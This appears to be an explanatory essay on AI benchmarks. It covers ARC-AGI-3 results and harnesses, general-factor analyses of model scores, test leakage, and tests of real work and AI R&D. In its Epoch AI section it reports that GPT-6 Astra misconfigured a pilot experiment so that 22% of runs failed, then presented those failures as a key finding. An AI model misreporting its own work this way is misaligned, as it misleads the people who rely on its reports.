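| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
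| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the adapter, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every setting. With the Standard harness, it did better with no hidden reasoning than with a little. This may be because a model with hidden reasoning turned off reasons more in the visible reply, which the harness keeps.

*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the widely compared scores of 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol came from different harnesses. The correction is fair, but the title goes too far, because the score on the same Standard harness still rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in about two months. The harness can't explain all of the adapter score either. Sol scored 7.8% on the hidden games and 13.3% on the public ones, and even tripling the higher figure gives only about 40%.

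ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should solve the games using only its own notes. This is a reasonable standard for a finished AGI, and the Standard harness is the better way to compare companies. The adapter is the better test of whether a model can learn a new game at all. It contains no advice about games, and it lets the model remember its reasoning, as people can.

Scores achieved with a harness built specifically for these games may partly reflect the intelligence of its designers. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against everything that had happened so far, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 95.35% on the public games this way, with no change to its weights. The researchers reran the games with weaker scores at a higher setting and kept the better score,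 which inflates the result somewhat.

Success with a specialised harness doesn't always carry over to other games. Before the launch, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses, gave them access to only three of the public games, and tested the harnesses on the rest. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from zero to 97.1% on a variant of one game. On another, it scored zero with or without the harness.

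### How earlier models failed

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 replays of two models that scored 0.43% and 0.18%. AI coding agents compared the models' reasoning with a written solution for each game, and a person checked the findings.

Most often, a model identified what an action did but not how to use it to reach the goal. In the bucket game, Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth move that one key turned the bucket. By its sixth, it had seen that another key dipped the bucket in paint. But it never formed a plan to turn the bucket first and then dip it to match the pattern, and it scored zero. Eight of the 11 people who tried this game finished it.

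The models also mistook the games for ones in their training data. GPT-5.5 treated the bucket game as a simulation of falling sand, and a game about combining keys as the arcade game Breakout. It then used its moves on actions that would have made sense in Breakout. This is negative transfer, because the models had learned plenty of game concepts but applied the wrong ones.

Completing a level didn't always help with the next one. Opus finished the first level of a game called ka59 in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The first level could be completed despite this mistake, but the second required pushing objects into matching shapes. Opus kept clicking on the targets and never recovered.

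The two models had opposite weaknesses. Opus settled on a theory quickly and kept it even when it was wrong. GPT-5.5 considered more theories, including correct ones, but didn't commit to any. In one game, it identified the mirror effect that was the key to the puzzle, then considered whether the game was Tetris, Frogger, Pong or the Tower of Hanoi.

### What GPT-6 Astra did differently

GPT-6 Astra described each game in a short set of rules and symbols. In a game with coloured mechanisms that extend and retract, it invented a shorthand. One plan read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are colours. Other notes listed each control's coordinates and effect, or recorded the turn number, the player's position and the direction it was facing. ARC Prize had seen other models take similar notes, but Astra's were more precise and fit more information into less space.

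Such notes address the first of the earlier failures. Once the rule "this control shortens that arm" is in the notes, the model can plan a whole sequence of moves before making any. In a separate test, ARC Prize gave Astra a sandbox for running code while it played a maze game with guards. Astra wrote one program to find its way through the maze, others to handle combat and moving patrols, and one to check its predictions against what happened on the screen. These programs formed a small library for a single game, much like the one DreamCoder built for each domain.

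With the adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected that an AI that managed to finish a game would still need much more exploration than a person. Instead, leading models tended either to fail to understand a game or to understand it and play about as efficiently as people.

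The comparison with people has some weaknesses. People had about 20 minutes for each game and got the bonus for finishing it, not for using few actions, so pressing a key to see what happened was often quicker than thinking. Astra could reason at length before each move. However, the human figure for each level comes only from people who completed it, which raises the standard on hard levels by excluding many of the weaker players.

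### A small model learns the rules of the games

The foundation also runs an annual competition for open-source systems that work without internet access. Faisal reports that four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2 in 2026, citing results that ARC Prize released on 4 December. Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, came first with 91.25%. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%. No one has claimed the $700,000 grand prize for a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3.

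*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a highly ranked team of agents based on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model that Frieder compressed to run on a single graphics card. Each agent guesses at the rules of a game and tests its guess with a short batch of actions. It writes confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts to files, which it can still read after its context has filled up. The best submission scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard in a nine-hour run.

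The model's weights were not trained on the test games, so it kept whatever it learned about their rules in its context and files. That makes the system a good example of fast learning with fixed weights. But it had some preparation for this kind of game. Frieder recorded the agents' play for use in further training, and one selected submission switched after six hours to weights trained by reinforcement learning. Frieder credits the result to many design and training choices, none of which was enough by itself.

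The competition also provides some of the best evidence that high scores don't depend on leaked games. ARC Prize has to send the semi-private games to companies' servers to test their models. It prohibits the companies from keeping the data, but acknowledges a risk of limited leakage. Competition entries, however, run offline, and ARC Prize shares the fully private games with very few partners.

ARC Prize's other check, tracking changes in the gap between public and semi-private scores, is less convincing. A shrinking gap can mean that the hidden games have leaked. In April, the *ARC-AGI-3* paper described the public games as easier than the hidden ones. The current testing policy describes the public games as harder, with models expected to do better on the semi-private set. So a high semi-private score could mean that those games have leaked or just that they are easier.

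### Had the models practised on similar games?

A developer could prepare a model for the hidden games without seeing them, by generating thousands of small grid games with unstated rules and training the model to play them by reinforcement learning. Such games suit reinforcement learning well because a program can check whether the player has completed a level. The model would learn how to investigate a grid game, just as AdA learned how to experiment in XLand, but that skill might not transfer to an unfamiliar office.

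There is no direct evidence that OpenAI did this with Astra. ARC Prize's report on the model doesn't discuss its training, and outsiders can't inspect the training data. The foundation tries to discount scores that come from targeting the benchmark. It has found one probable sign of such training, in Gemini's knowledge of the colour code, but reports nothing comparable for Astra.

Some smaller models do well on the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 but poorly on the games of ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize lists Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, at 81.7% on the puzzles and 2.55% on the games. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% and 5.81%, and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 61.3% and 2.82%. A person who could solve most of the puzzles would probably do well at the games too, so these models' skill with puzzles seems not to have carried over. That skill may depend on heavy practice with that kind of puzzle, as ARC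 Prize suspects. But the games also require a player to keep track of what happened over hundreds of moves, and small models may simply be bad at that.

The leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all passed 97% between September and November. The models may have become much better at learning in general, or all three companies may have started training on interactive games after their models did badly in the spring, or both.

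This uncertainty matters because of an argument about how AI models generalize. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that reasoning models can automate a domain only if pretraining covered it well and the model can get exact feedback on whether its answers are correct. It concludes that AI reasoning is tied to the domains in its training in a way that human reasoning isn't. Astra's success is strong evidence against this view if it had never practised on games like these, but would be expected under it if Astra had practised on thousands.

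Astra may owe its speed to earlier practice, like Fast, the quicker agent in the worked example of Chollet's formula. ARC-AGI-3 measures experience in the game very well and limits the knowledge that a game requires, but it can't measure what a player already knows.

### How far the result extends

ARC Prize regards Astra's scores as a major milestone and "meaningful progress towards generalization", but doesn't consider the model an AGI. It points out that the games are deterministic, have fixed goals, and lack the complexity of the real world.

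Deterministic environments are much easier to learn. If pressing a key turns the bucket, it will do so again in the same situation, so an agent can learn the rule from one observation. A doctor who gives a drug to one patient and sees an improvement has learned very little, because the patient might have recovered anyway. An agent in medicine would need many cases, and misleading patterns among them could confuse it, as seems to have happened in Asawa and colleagues' medical tests.

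The games also teach their own rules. The first level introduces the basic idea, each later level builds on it, and the game clearly shows when the player has succeeded. New employees rarely get such a good introduction to a job, and they may wait months to find out whether an early decision was right.

Computing cost is a weaker objection. Astra's run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. An agent that needs few actions can therefore still be expensive to run. But Frieder's system did fairly well on one graphics card, and the price of a given level of performance may continue to fall. In a laboratory or a hospital, where each action is slow or risky, extra computation may be well worth the cost.

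ARC-AGI-3 tests learning only within one game at a time, but a general learner should also get better at learning as it moves from one game to the next. *Continual-ARC* (2026) tests this by giving a model a series of tasks, letting it keep what it learns, and comparing the effort it needs with that of a copy whose memory has been wiped. In early results for the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, experience reduced the effort by 37% on grid puzzles the model had seen before and by 13% on games it had seen before, but did not reduce it on new puzzles or games.

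So Kimi remembered particular tasks but apparently didn't learn anything about how to approach new ones. The results cover a single model and a few simple forms of memory, and don't include Astra. Transfer is also hard to find in these games, since ARC Prize designed them to have as little in common as possible. A series of games that shared some hidden rules would more fairly test whether an agent can carry a concept from one game to the next.

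Faisal reports that the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. The first scores will probably measure general learning better than those published six months later, because developers will have had less time to train on similar tasks.

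## Do high scores on many benchmarks show one general ability?

ARC-AGI-3 covers a single family of games, so even a perfect score is weak evidence of breadth. But the leading models also score well in mathematics, programming, science and many other subjects, and a model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how 17 benchmarks rank models. A rank correlation of 1 means that two benchmarks rank the models in the same order, and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and still 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories.

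One explanation is that models have a single general ability and the better models have more of it. The psychologist Charles Spearman proposed the same explanation for people in 1904, after noticing that those who did well on one mental test tended to do well on the others. Factor analysis, the statistical method that grew out of his work, is now common in AI research.

### From a table of scores to a general factor

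Suppose four models take three tests. The last column comes from the calculation below.

| Model | Mathematics | Programming | Law | General score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 30 | 50 | −1.8 |
| B | 40 | 40 | 40 | −1.3 |
| C | 60 | 60 | 60 | +1.3 |
| D | 80 | 50 | 70 | +1.8 |

Scores in mathematics are more spread out than scores on the other tests, so the first step is to rescale each test to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Model A's 20 in mathematics, for example, becomes −1.34. Mathematics has a correlation of 0.8 with each of the other tests, and programming and law have a correlation of 0.6 with each other.

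Principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis, finds the weighted sum of the tests that varies most from model to model. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise larger weights could increase the variance without limit. Here the weights are 0.61 for mathematics and 0.56 each for programming and law, so the sum is close to a plain average. This sum, the first component, has a variance of 2.47. Each rescaled test has a variance of 1, so the first component accounts for 82% of the total variance of 3. Because all its weights are positive, researchers would call it a general factor. A second component, which contrasts programming with law, accounts for another 13%.

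Factor analysis in the strict sense splits each test's variance into a part shared with other tests and a part unique to that test, and describes only the shared part. Percentages from the two methods aren't directly comparable.

### What researchers have found in AI models

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) analyzed how 77 models that had only been pretrained scored on eight benchmarks covering knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and other subjects. The first principal component accounted for nearly 80% of the variance in scores, and the first three together for about 97%. Using these components and data only from models weaker than GPT-3.5, the researchers could accurately predict how well GPT-4 would do as an agent.

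Epoch AI goes further and gives each model a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Overview* of the index lists 41 benchmarks as its sources. Few models have taken all of them, so the index estimates the difficulty of each benchmark from the models that it has in common with others. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha (C - D)}}$$

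C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates models near that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. ARC-AGI and WeirdML both have a difficulty of about 145, but ARC-AGI has a higher α. A model with a capability of 150 should score 72% on ARC-AGI and 59% on WeirdML, while a model with a capability of 140 should score 25% and 39%.

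Epoch AI rates models on a scale fixed by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It puts Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, at about 162, and finds that the best models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) compares these points to IQ points and argues that they have no natural size. Going from 130 to 140 need not be the same improvement as going from 150 to 160.

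The formula allows each model only one capability, so it assumes a general factor. Late in 2025, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examined what such a factor leaves out. The first component accounted for only about half the variance. Models that were good at operating computers but weak at vision and advanced mathematics scored high on a second component, which was of borderline statistical significance. The five highest-scoring models on it were all versions of Claude, hence the title.

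Several researchers repeated this kind of analysis in 2026. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, used thousands of openly available models, while Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, used a few major releases. Zhu's *One Capability or Many* (2026) is the most recent broad analysis and uses data from July. Two other papers looked at particular kinds of test. *CogBattery* (2026) gave models psychological tests designed for people, and *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) covered cybersecurity.

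| Analysis | Models | Tests | Share of variance in the first factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 benchmarks | Nearly 80% |
| Epoch AI | Not stated | Up to 39 benchmarks | About 50% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 parts of one benchmark | 72% of shared variance |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 benchmarks | 90% |
| *CogBattery* | 54 | Human psychological tests | 39% |
| *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* | 10 | 23 cybersecurity tasks | 95% |
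| Zhu | 96 | 12 benchmarks | 79% |

(Zhu's 96 include some models at several reasoning settings.)

The highest share comes from the narrowest set of tests, so a dominant factor does not by itself show breadth. The number of factors also depends on the method. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) reports eight factors where most analyses keep one, and Zhu attributes such differences partly to researchers' rules for how many factors to keep.

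Zhu also predicted models' scores on each of four benchmarks that imitate paid work from their results on the other 11. A simple average of those results explained 77% of the variance, and three factors explained 81%. This improvement was small but fairly reliable with the statistical methods that fit best, though it reversed with another family of methods. A single number therefore captures most of the differences between models on these tests, but probably not all of them.

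### Separate skills can rise together

A company could sell a chess program, a translator and a tax calculator in one box. If it hired more engineers every year and improved all three, four successive versions might score 20, 40, 60 and 80 on tests of each skill. The scores on the three tests would then correlate perfectly, and the first principal component would account for all the variance, even though the programs share nothing. Improving the translator would not improve the chess program, and no version of the box could learn a fourth skill.

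Language models are much more unified than this, but differences in the computing used to train them also make their scores on different benchmarks rise together. Ruan and colleagues found that within a family of models, such as the three sizes of Llama 2, each tenfold increase in training computing adds about the same amount to the general score. A bigger model trained on more data does better at both law and chemistry, whether or not skill in one helps with the other. Release date has a similar effect, and Epoch AI points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task.

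Researchers can adjust for model size and release date. Kearns estimated each model's expected scores from its size, then correlated what was left over. The average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. Zhu removed the effect of release date, and the first factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the margin of error is so wide that the true change could be zero.

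So size and date explain part of the general factor, but a good deal remains. Kearns argues that the factor is mostly a stand-in for size, because it split into two main factors, with 41% and 36% of the shared variance, in a statistical model that took size into account. But that model also rescaled the scores, which probably caused the split, since rescaling them without using size gave almost the same result, 41% and 37%.

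What remains after these adjustments is still hard to interpret. Two models of the same size and date can differ in the quality of their data or the skill of their developers, and a good team tends to do well at everything it attempts. In *AI Cartography* (2026), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues found that who submitted a model to a public leaderboard explained about 9% of the variation in scores, more than the model's architecture did. On the other hand, newer models may be better partly because they have more general ability, in which case adjusting for date removes some of what researchers are looking for.

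Epoch AI describes two extreme possibilities. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, so developers can only raise or lower performance on all of them together. In a "contingent" world, each ability needs its own work, and developers do all of that work because customers want every ability. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI sees the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models at the time were not exceptional at advanced mathematics.

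Experiments can show better than correlations whether high scores come from one general ability or from separate training in each domain. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, training in any domain helped with mathematics, but improving at logic puzzles mostly required training on logic puzzles. At least for small models, this suggests that ability is neither fully general nor fully specific to each domain.

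### How the human g factor differs

In people, the general factor is called g, and it typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variance in scores on a set of mental tests. The evidence for it is strong. Krakauer cites research in which separately designed sets of tests gave almost the same g, with correlations above 0.95. The factor also helps predict school results and job performance.

The first factor usually explains more of the variation in scores among AI models than among people, but this doesn't mean the models are more general. If a researcher tested children aged 6 to 16 on reading, arithmetic and the long jump, all three results would be closely correlated, because older children are better at all three. Among children of the same age, long jump results would be much less correlated with the other two. A sample of AI models resembles the mixed-age group, since it can include both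 a small model from 2023 and the best model of 2026.

Krakauer points to a deeper difference between AI models and the people in these studies, who come from a natural population and were not designed to do well on the tests. Developers build each model to improve on earlier ones, train it on much the same internet text as their rivals use, and work towards known benchmarks, so scores on those benchmarks will tend to rise together.

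Even in people, g may not be a single thing in the brain. In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that a general factor can arise if each test draws on many small, separate mental processes and different tests share some of them. A more recent theory is that abilities help one another grow during childhood, as when better reading makes it easier to learn history.

Tests also may not measure the same thing in models as in people. In *CogBattery*, a correlation between working-memory tests was 0.32 in people but only 0.08 in models. The tests gave consistent results for the models, so random error can't explain the difference.

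### Leaked questions, familiar questions and easy grading

Benchmark questions often end up on the web with their answers, and from there in training data. Suppose a model can solve half the questions on a 100-question test without having seen them, and has memorised the answers to 20 of the 100. It will score about 60, with 20 from memory and 40 from solving half of the other 80. If newer models train on more of the web, their training data may include more of every test. This can raise many scores at once and make the general factor look stronger.

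Zhu cites a 2026 analysis of an AI price index based on benchmark scores. Excluding the benchmarks suspected of leakage barely changed the ranking of the models (the rank correlation was 0.998), but it shifted the index by 0.49 log points a year, a factor of about 1.6. Some of that shift may come from using fewer benchmarks. Still, a stable ranking is poor evidence that tests haven't leaked, because leakage that helps every model equally doesn't change their order.

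Developers can train on thousands of similar questions even when a benchmark's own questions are secret, as ARC Prize suspects they did with its coloured grids. *From Benchmarks to Skills* found that the best models for seven of its eight skills were fairly small, with 7 to 13 billion weights, and had training that closely matched the skill. Most larger models were near the average. A small model trained heavily on classifying short texts may really be good at it, but its high score is no reason to expect it to do well on other tasks.

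Models that do well on familiar questions can also fail when a question changes in an important way. The usual formula for a pendulum's swing, for instance, is accurate only for small swings. *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models* (2026) tested models on problems from the atmospheric and environmental sciences, inside and outside the conditions where a formula holds. With reasoning off, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and MiniMax-M3 scored 12 to 32 points lower outside those conditions. Turning reasoning on helped some open models and made others worse. But GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 had no detectable loss on a second set of problems, so the weakness isn't universal. The weakness could also come from textbooks in the pretraining data, which mostly use formulas where they work, rather than from training aimed at tests.

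Benchmarks also favour tasks that are easy to grade. The one Kearns analysed, BIG-Bench Hard, contains 23 of the 204 tasks in an earlier collection. Its makers kept a task only if it had enough questions, its answers were simple to score, and no model had beaten the average human rater on it. Ease of grading also affects training sets, and was part of the reason Cheng and colleagues discarded nearly all their science questions. If developers train and test mainly on easily graded tasks, a general factor may reflect what those tasks have in common.

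Some evidence suggests that the pattern extends to creativity. *AGC-Bench* (2026) tested 83 models in six areas of creativity, and one factor accounted for 81.5% of the variance. The result was similar without storytelling. However, automatic scores for creativity are open to dispute, and a factor within creative tasks has the same possible explanations as any other.

### A profile of abilities in place of an average

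*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines an AGI as an AI with at least the mental range and skill of a well-educated adult. It divides this into ten abilities, each worth 10% of a total score. The list comes from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of factor analyses of human test results.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
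|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

These scores are now out of date. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models, and in November *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still used the 2025 figures. There is no comparable profile of the models that solved ARC-AGI-3.

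GPT-5's ten separate scores are more informative than its total of 57. It had full marks in mathematics and none for storing long-term memories, which Hendrycks and colleagues define as the capability to continually learn new information. That is one of the abilities a general learner needs most, yet a developer could raise the total to 67 without improving memory storage. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) questions the use of an average for this reason. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, would give GPT-5 zero because one of its scores is zero.

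In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) also objects to the equal weights and adds that the framework tests each system only once. Two of the framework's ten abilities do involve learning. For example, reasoning about new problems includes working out an unstated rule from feedback. But a single test can't show how well a system would do an unfamiliar job after a month of experience in it.

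### Testing before and after practice

A test of general learning would have to record how well a system performs before and after practice, and how much practice it had. Suppose an examiner writes a tax code for an imaginary country. Three models attempt 100 cases, practise on other cases with feedback, and then attempt 100 new cases of the same difficulty.

| Model | Score before | Practice cases | Score after |
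|---|---|---|---|
| P | 70 | 20 | 75 |
| Q | 20 | 20 | 75 |
| R | 20 | 2,000 | 75 |

P would score highest on an ordinary benchmark given at the start, and P, Q and R would score the same on one given at the end. The three figures together show that Q learned fastest, since R needed 100 times as much practice to reach the same score. P may know a lot about real tax codes, which is useful, but the table contains little evidence that it learned anything, because chance could easily produce a five-point difference in a test of this size.

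The examiner also needs to give both tests to a copy of each model that doesn't practise, because a model may learn something from attempting the first 100 cases. Comparing gains puts P at a disadvantage, since it could gain at most 30 points. It would be better to set a target score, say 90, and count how many cases each model needs to reach it.

A model that scores low before practice may still have been prepared by its training. DeepMind's AdA, for instance, was tested only after the equivalent of a century's practice in XLand. A fair test would therefore use many unrelated domains, preferably ones invented after the models were trained. As a simpler check, Epoch AI has suggested seeing whether results on an unusual benchmark that hasn't leaked still follow the general factor. It concedes that outsiders can't tell what is unusual for a model, because they don't know its training data.

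With enough results of this kind, researchers could apply factor analysis to the amount of practice each model needed. Suppose the models that needed the least practice to master the tax code also needed the least to master an invented card game and an invented laboratory procedure, even among models of similar size and date. That would be much better evidence of a general ability to learn than high scores on 12 benchmarks.

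Developers could test for transfer more directly by training one of two identical copies of a model in ten domains, then counting how many practice cases each copy needed to learn an eleventh. If the trained copy needed 20 cases and the other needed 200, training in the first ten domains would have made it a better learner. If both needed 200, the training would not have improved its ability to learn, even if it could now pass many more benchmarks.

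## Do high scores carry over to real work?

Epoch AI's staff plan research projects, analyse data, design charts and write short articles. In the autumn of 2026, it gave some of this work to leading AI models and graded the results by the standards it would apply to an employee. Developers have little reason to train a model for one small employer's requirements, so a good result here is less likely to come from targeted training than a good result on a well-known benchmark.

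### Work at Epoch AI

Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that six models attempted 11 tasks in the first round. Each task had a rubric listing what an employee would have to get right. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that a score of 65% means the work met 65% of the items. Only a score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand over the task to a model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with averages of 65%.

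The models did better at well-defined jobs such as coding and data analysis than at jobs that call for judgement. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run. In a pilot experiment testing other models, Astra set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 saw many examples of Epoch AI's graphics but still drew a chart too crowded to read easily, while a staff designer produced a clean, simple one.

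When a model's work scores 65%, an employee may have more than 35% of the work left to do, because the missing items may be the hardest and someone has to find the mistakes before fixing them. If a report takes an employee ten hours to write, and a model's draft takes three hours to check and seven to fix, the draft saves no time.

The second round included newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Two Claude models did reach contractor level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which would make it hard for them to learn from good examples.

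Epoch AI's choice of tasks makes the models look slightly worse than they are. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If the task had stayed, some model would presumably have met the standard on it. Progress has also been fast. In February, Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho tried to get AI to do several of his own tasks, and it failed them all. One was moving an article from Google Docs to two websites. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, he gave even odds that AI would manage this by mid-2028.

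### Equal on the index, 17 points apart

The two newest models roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in a later issue of *The Epoch Brief*). Yet they were 17 points apart on Epoch AI's own work.

An index can hide differences because it combines many results into one number. Lee gives an example from the previous generation in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Fable 5.1 scored 164, but Fable led 167 to 164 on software engineering. Astra made up for this with a record 170 in mathematics.

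A gap of 17 points could also be quite ordinary. When Zhu used the average of other benchmarks to predict scores on tests that imitate paid work, 23% of the variance remained unexplained. If models' scores on a work test have a standard deviation of 20 points, the unexplained part has a standard deviation of about 10. Two models with the same average on the other benchmarks would then typically differ by around 14 points on the work test.

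The gap doesn't show that Fable 5.2 is better at work in general either, because another test of professional work ranks the two models the other way round. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026; Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, not the podcaster) introduced a benchmark of 206 tasks, which fourteen specialist companies helped to make. The tasks cover 11 valuable domains, including chip design, law, finance and biology. The best model scored just 12% at first. Later in November, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall, despite its poor results in software engineering.

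So an employer can't judge a model's usefulness from an index or from its results at another company. Fable 5.2 may have been trained more on writing and design, or its default behavior may happen to match Epoch AI's preferences. It may also be better at working out what an unfamiliar employer wants, which would matter most for general learning. A single score for each task can't show whether it is.

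### What freelance clients would accept

The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of occupations, including architecture, animation, audio production, data analysis and web design. Its projects come from online freelance markets. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with what a paid professional delivered for the same brief. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good.

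The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The newer models also had better harnesses, so improvements in the models may not account for the whole increase. The developers of these models have since released stronger models.

These rates are compatible with Epoch AI's much higher averages of 65% and 82%, because Epoch AI gives credit for every item a model gets right, while a client accepts or rejects the whole job. If a project has 20 separate requirements, a model that meets each one 91% of the time will meet all 20 in only about 15% of projects. If it improves to 98% on each requirement, it will complete about 67%. Automation rates can therefore stay low for a long time and then rise quickly, even if the model's skills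 improve steadily.

In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed this index and two other tests of professional work, GDPval and APEX-Agents. They expect progress on all three to correlate with real usefulness. But they don't think even high scores would show that AI could do a whole job, because the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. A freelance animator gets a written brief and the necessary files, while an employee often has to find out what the problem is, who knows about it and whether it's worth solving.

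### How long a task can an agent finish?

METR measures agents by the length of the tasks they can do. It first records how long skilled people take. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that it completes half the time. METR estimates this by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures. A simple curve of the right shape is

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

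Here *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours, *h* is the time horizon, and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 27 hours and β set to 1, the model would complete 90% of three-hour tasks, 50% of 27-hour tasks and 10% of 243-hour tasks. A model with a long horizon can therefore still fail often on much shorter tasks. The horizon measures how long the work would take a person, not how long the model spends on it.

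In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* put the doubling time of models' time horizons at about 3.6 months, or roughly a tenfold increase each year. The best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about an hour in March 2025. In January 2026, AXRP's *47*, a podcast interview with METR's David Rein, gave a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. METR changed its tasks over this period, so these figures aren't exactly comparable.

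METR had to change its tasks because the models had become too capable for them. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most tasks behind the original calculation took contractors eight hours or less. Longer tasks are expensive to build and to time. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars. If horizons grow tenfold in another year, tasks near the new limit will take about 270 hours, and timing two people on each of 50 such tasks will take 27,000 hours.

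The tasks are still largely software, and models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises people for treating the results as a forecast for knowledge workers in general. That criticism is fair, though METR also finds that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score. A 27-hour horizon in software can't be carried over to law or nursing, where nobody has measured one in the same way. The rate of progress may also differ between fields. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a speed-up mainly in programming and mathematics, and warned that it might be smaller where answers are hard to check.

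METR's tasks also leave out much of what an employee learns about an employer. A contractor who has never seen a program may need 27 hours to change it, while the person who wrote it might need five. An AI that matches the contractor hasn't necessarily matched the person who wrote the program.

### Inventing a training method

Most of these tests use problems that people already know how to solve, so a model's training data may have included the solution or something close enough to adapt. To test whether models could come up with something new, Epoch AI asked them to invent a training method and compared their attempts with a method that researchers published after the models' training data ended.

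*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours on a graphics chip, but no internet access, to find a method that would beat a strong existing one. The existing method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had to think of ideas, program them, run the experiments and decide what to try next.

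Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement on a generous reading. But its method slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% when Epoch AI adjusted for this and counted only what the rules allowed. For example, if the existing method had scored 50 and SDPO 60, Sol's would have scored 51.5. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to. In Epoch AI's full report, Fable 5's gain was 2%, too small to count as a real improvement.

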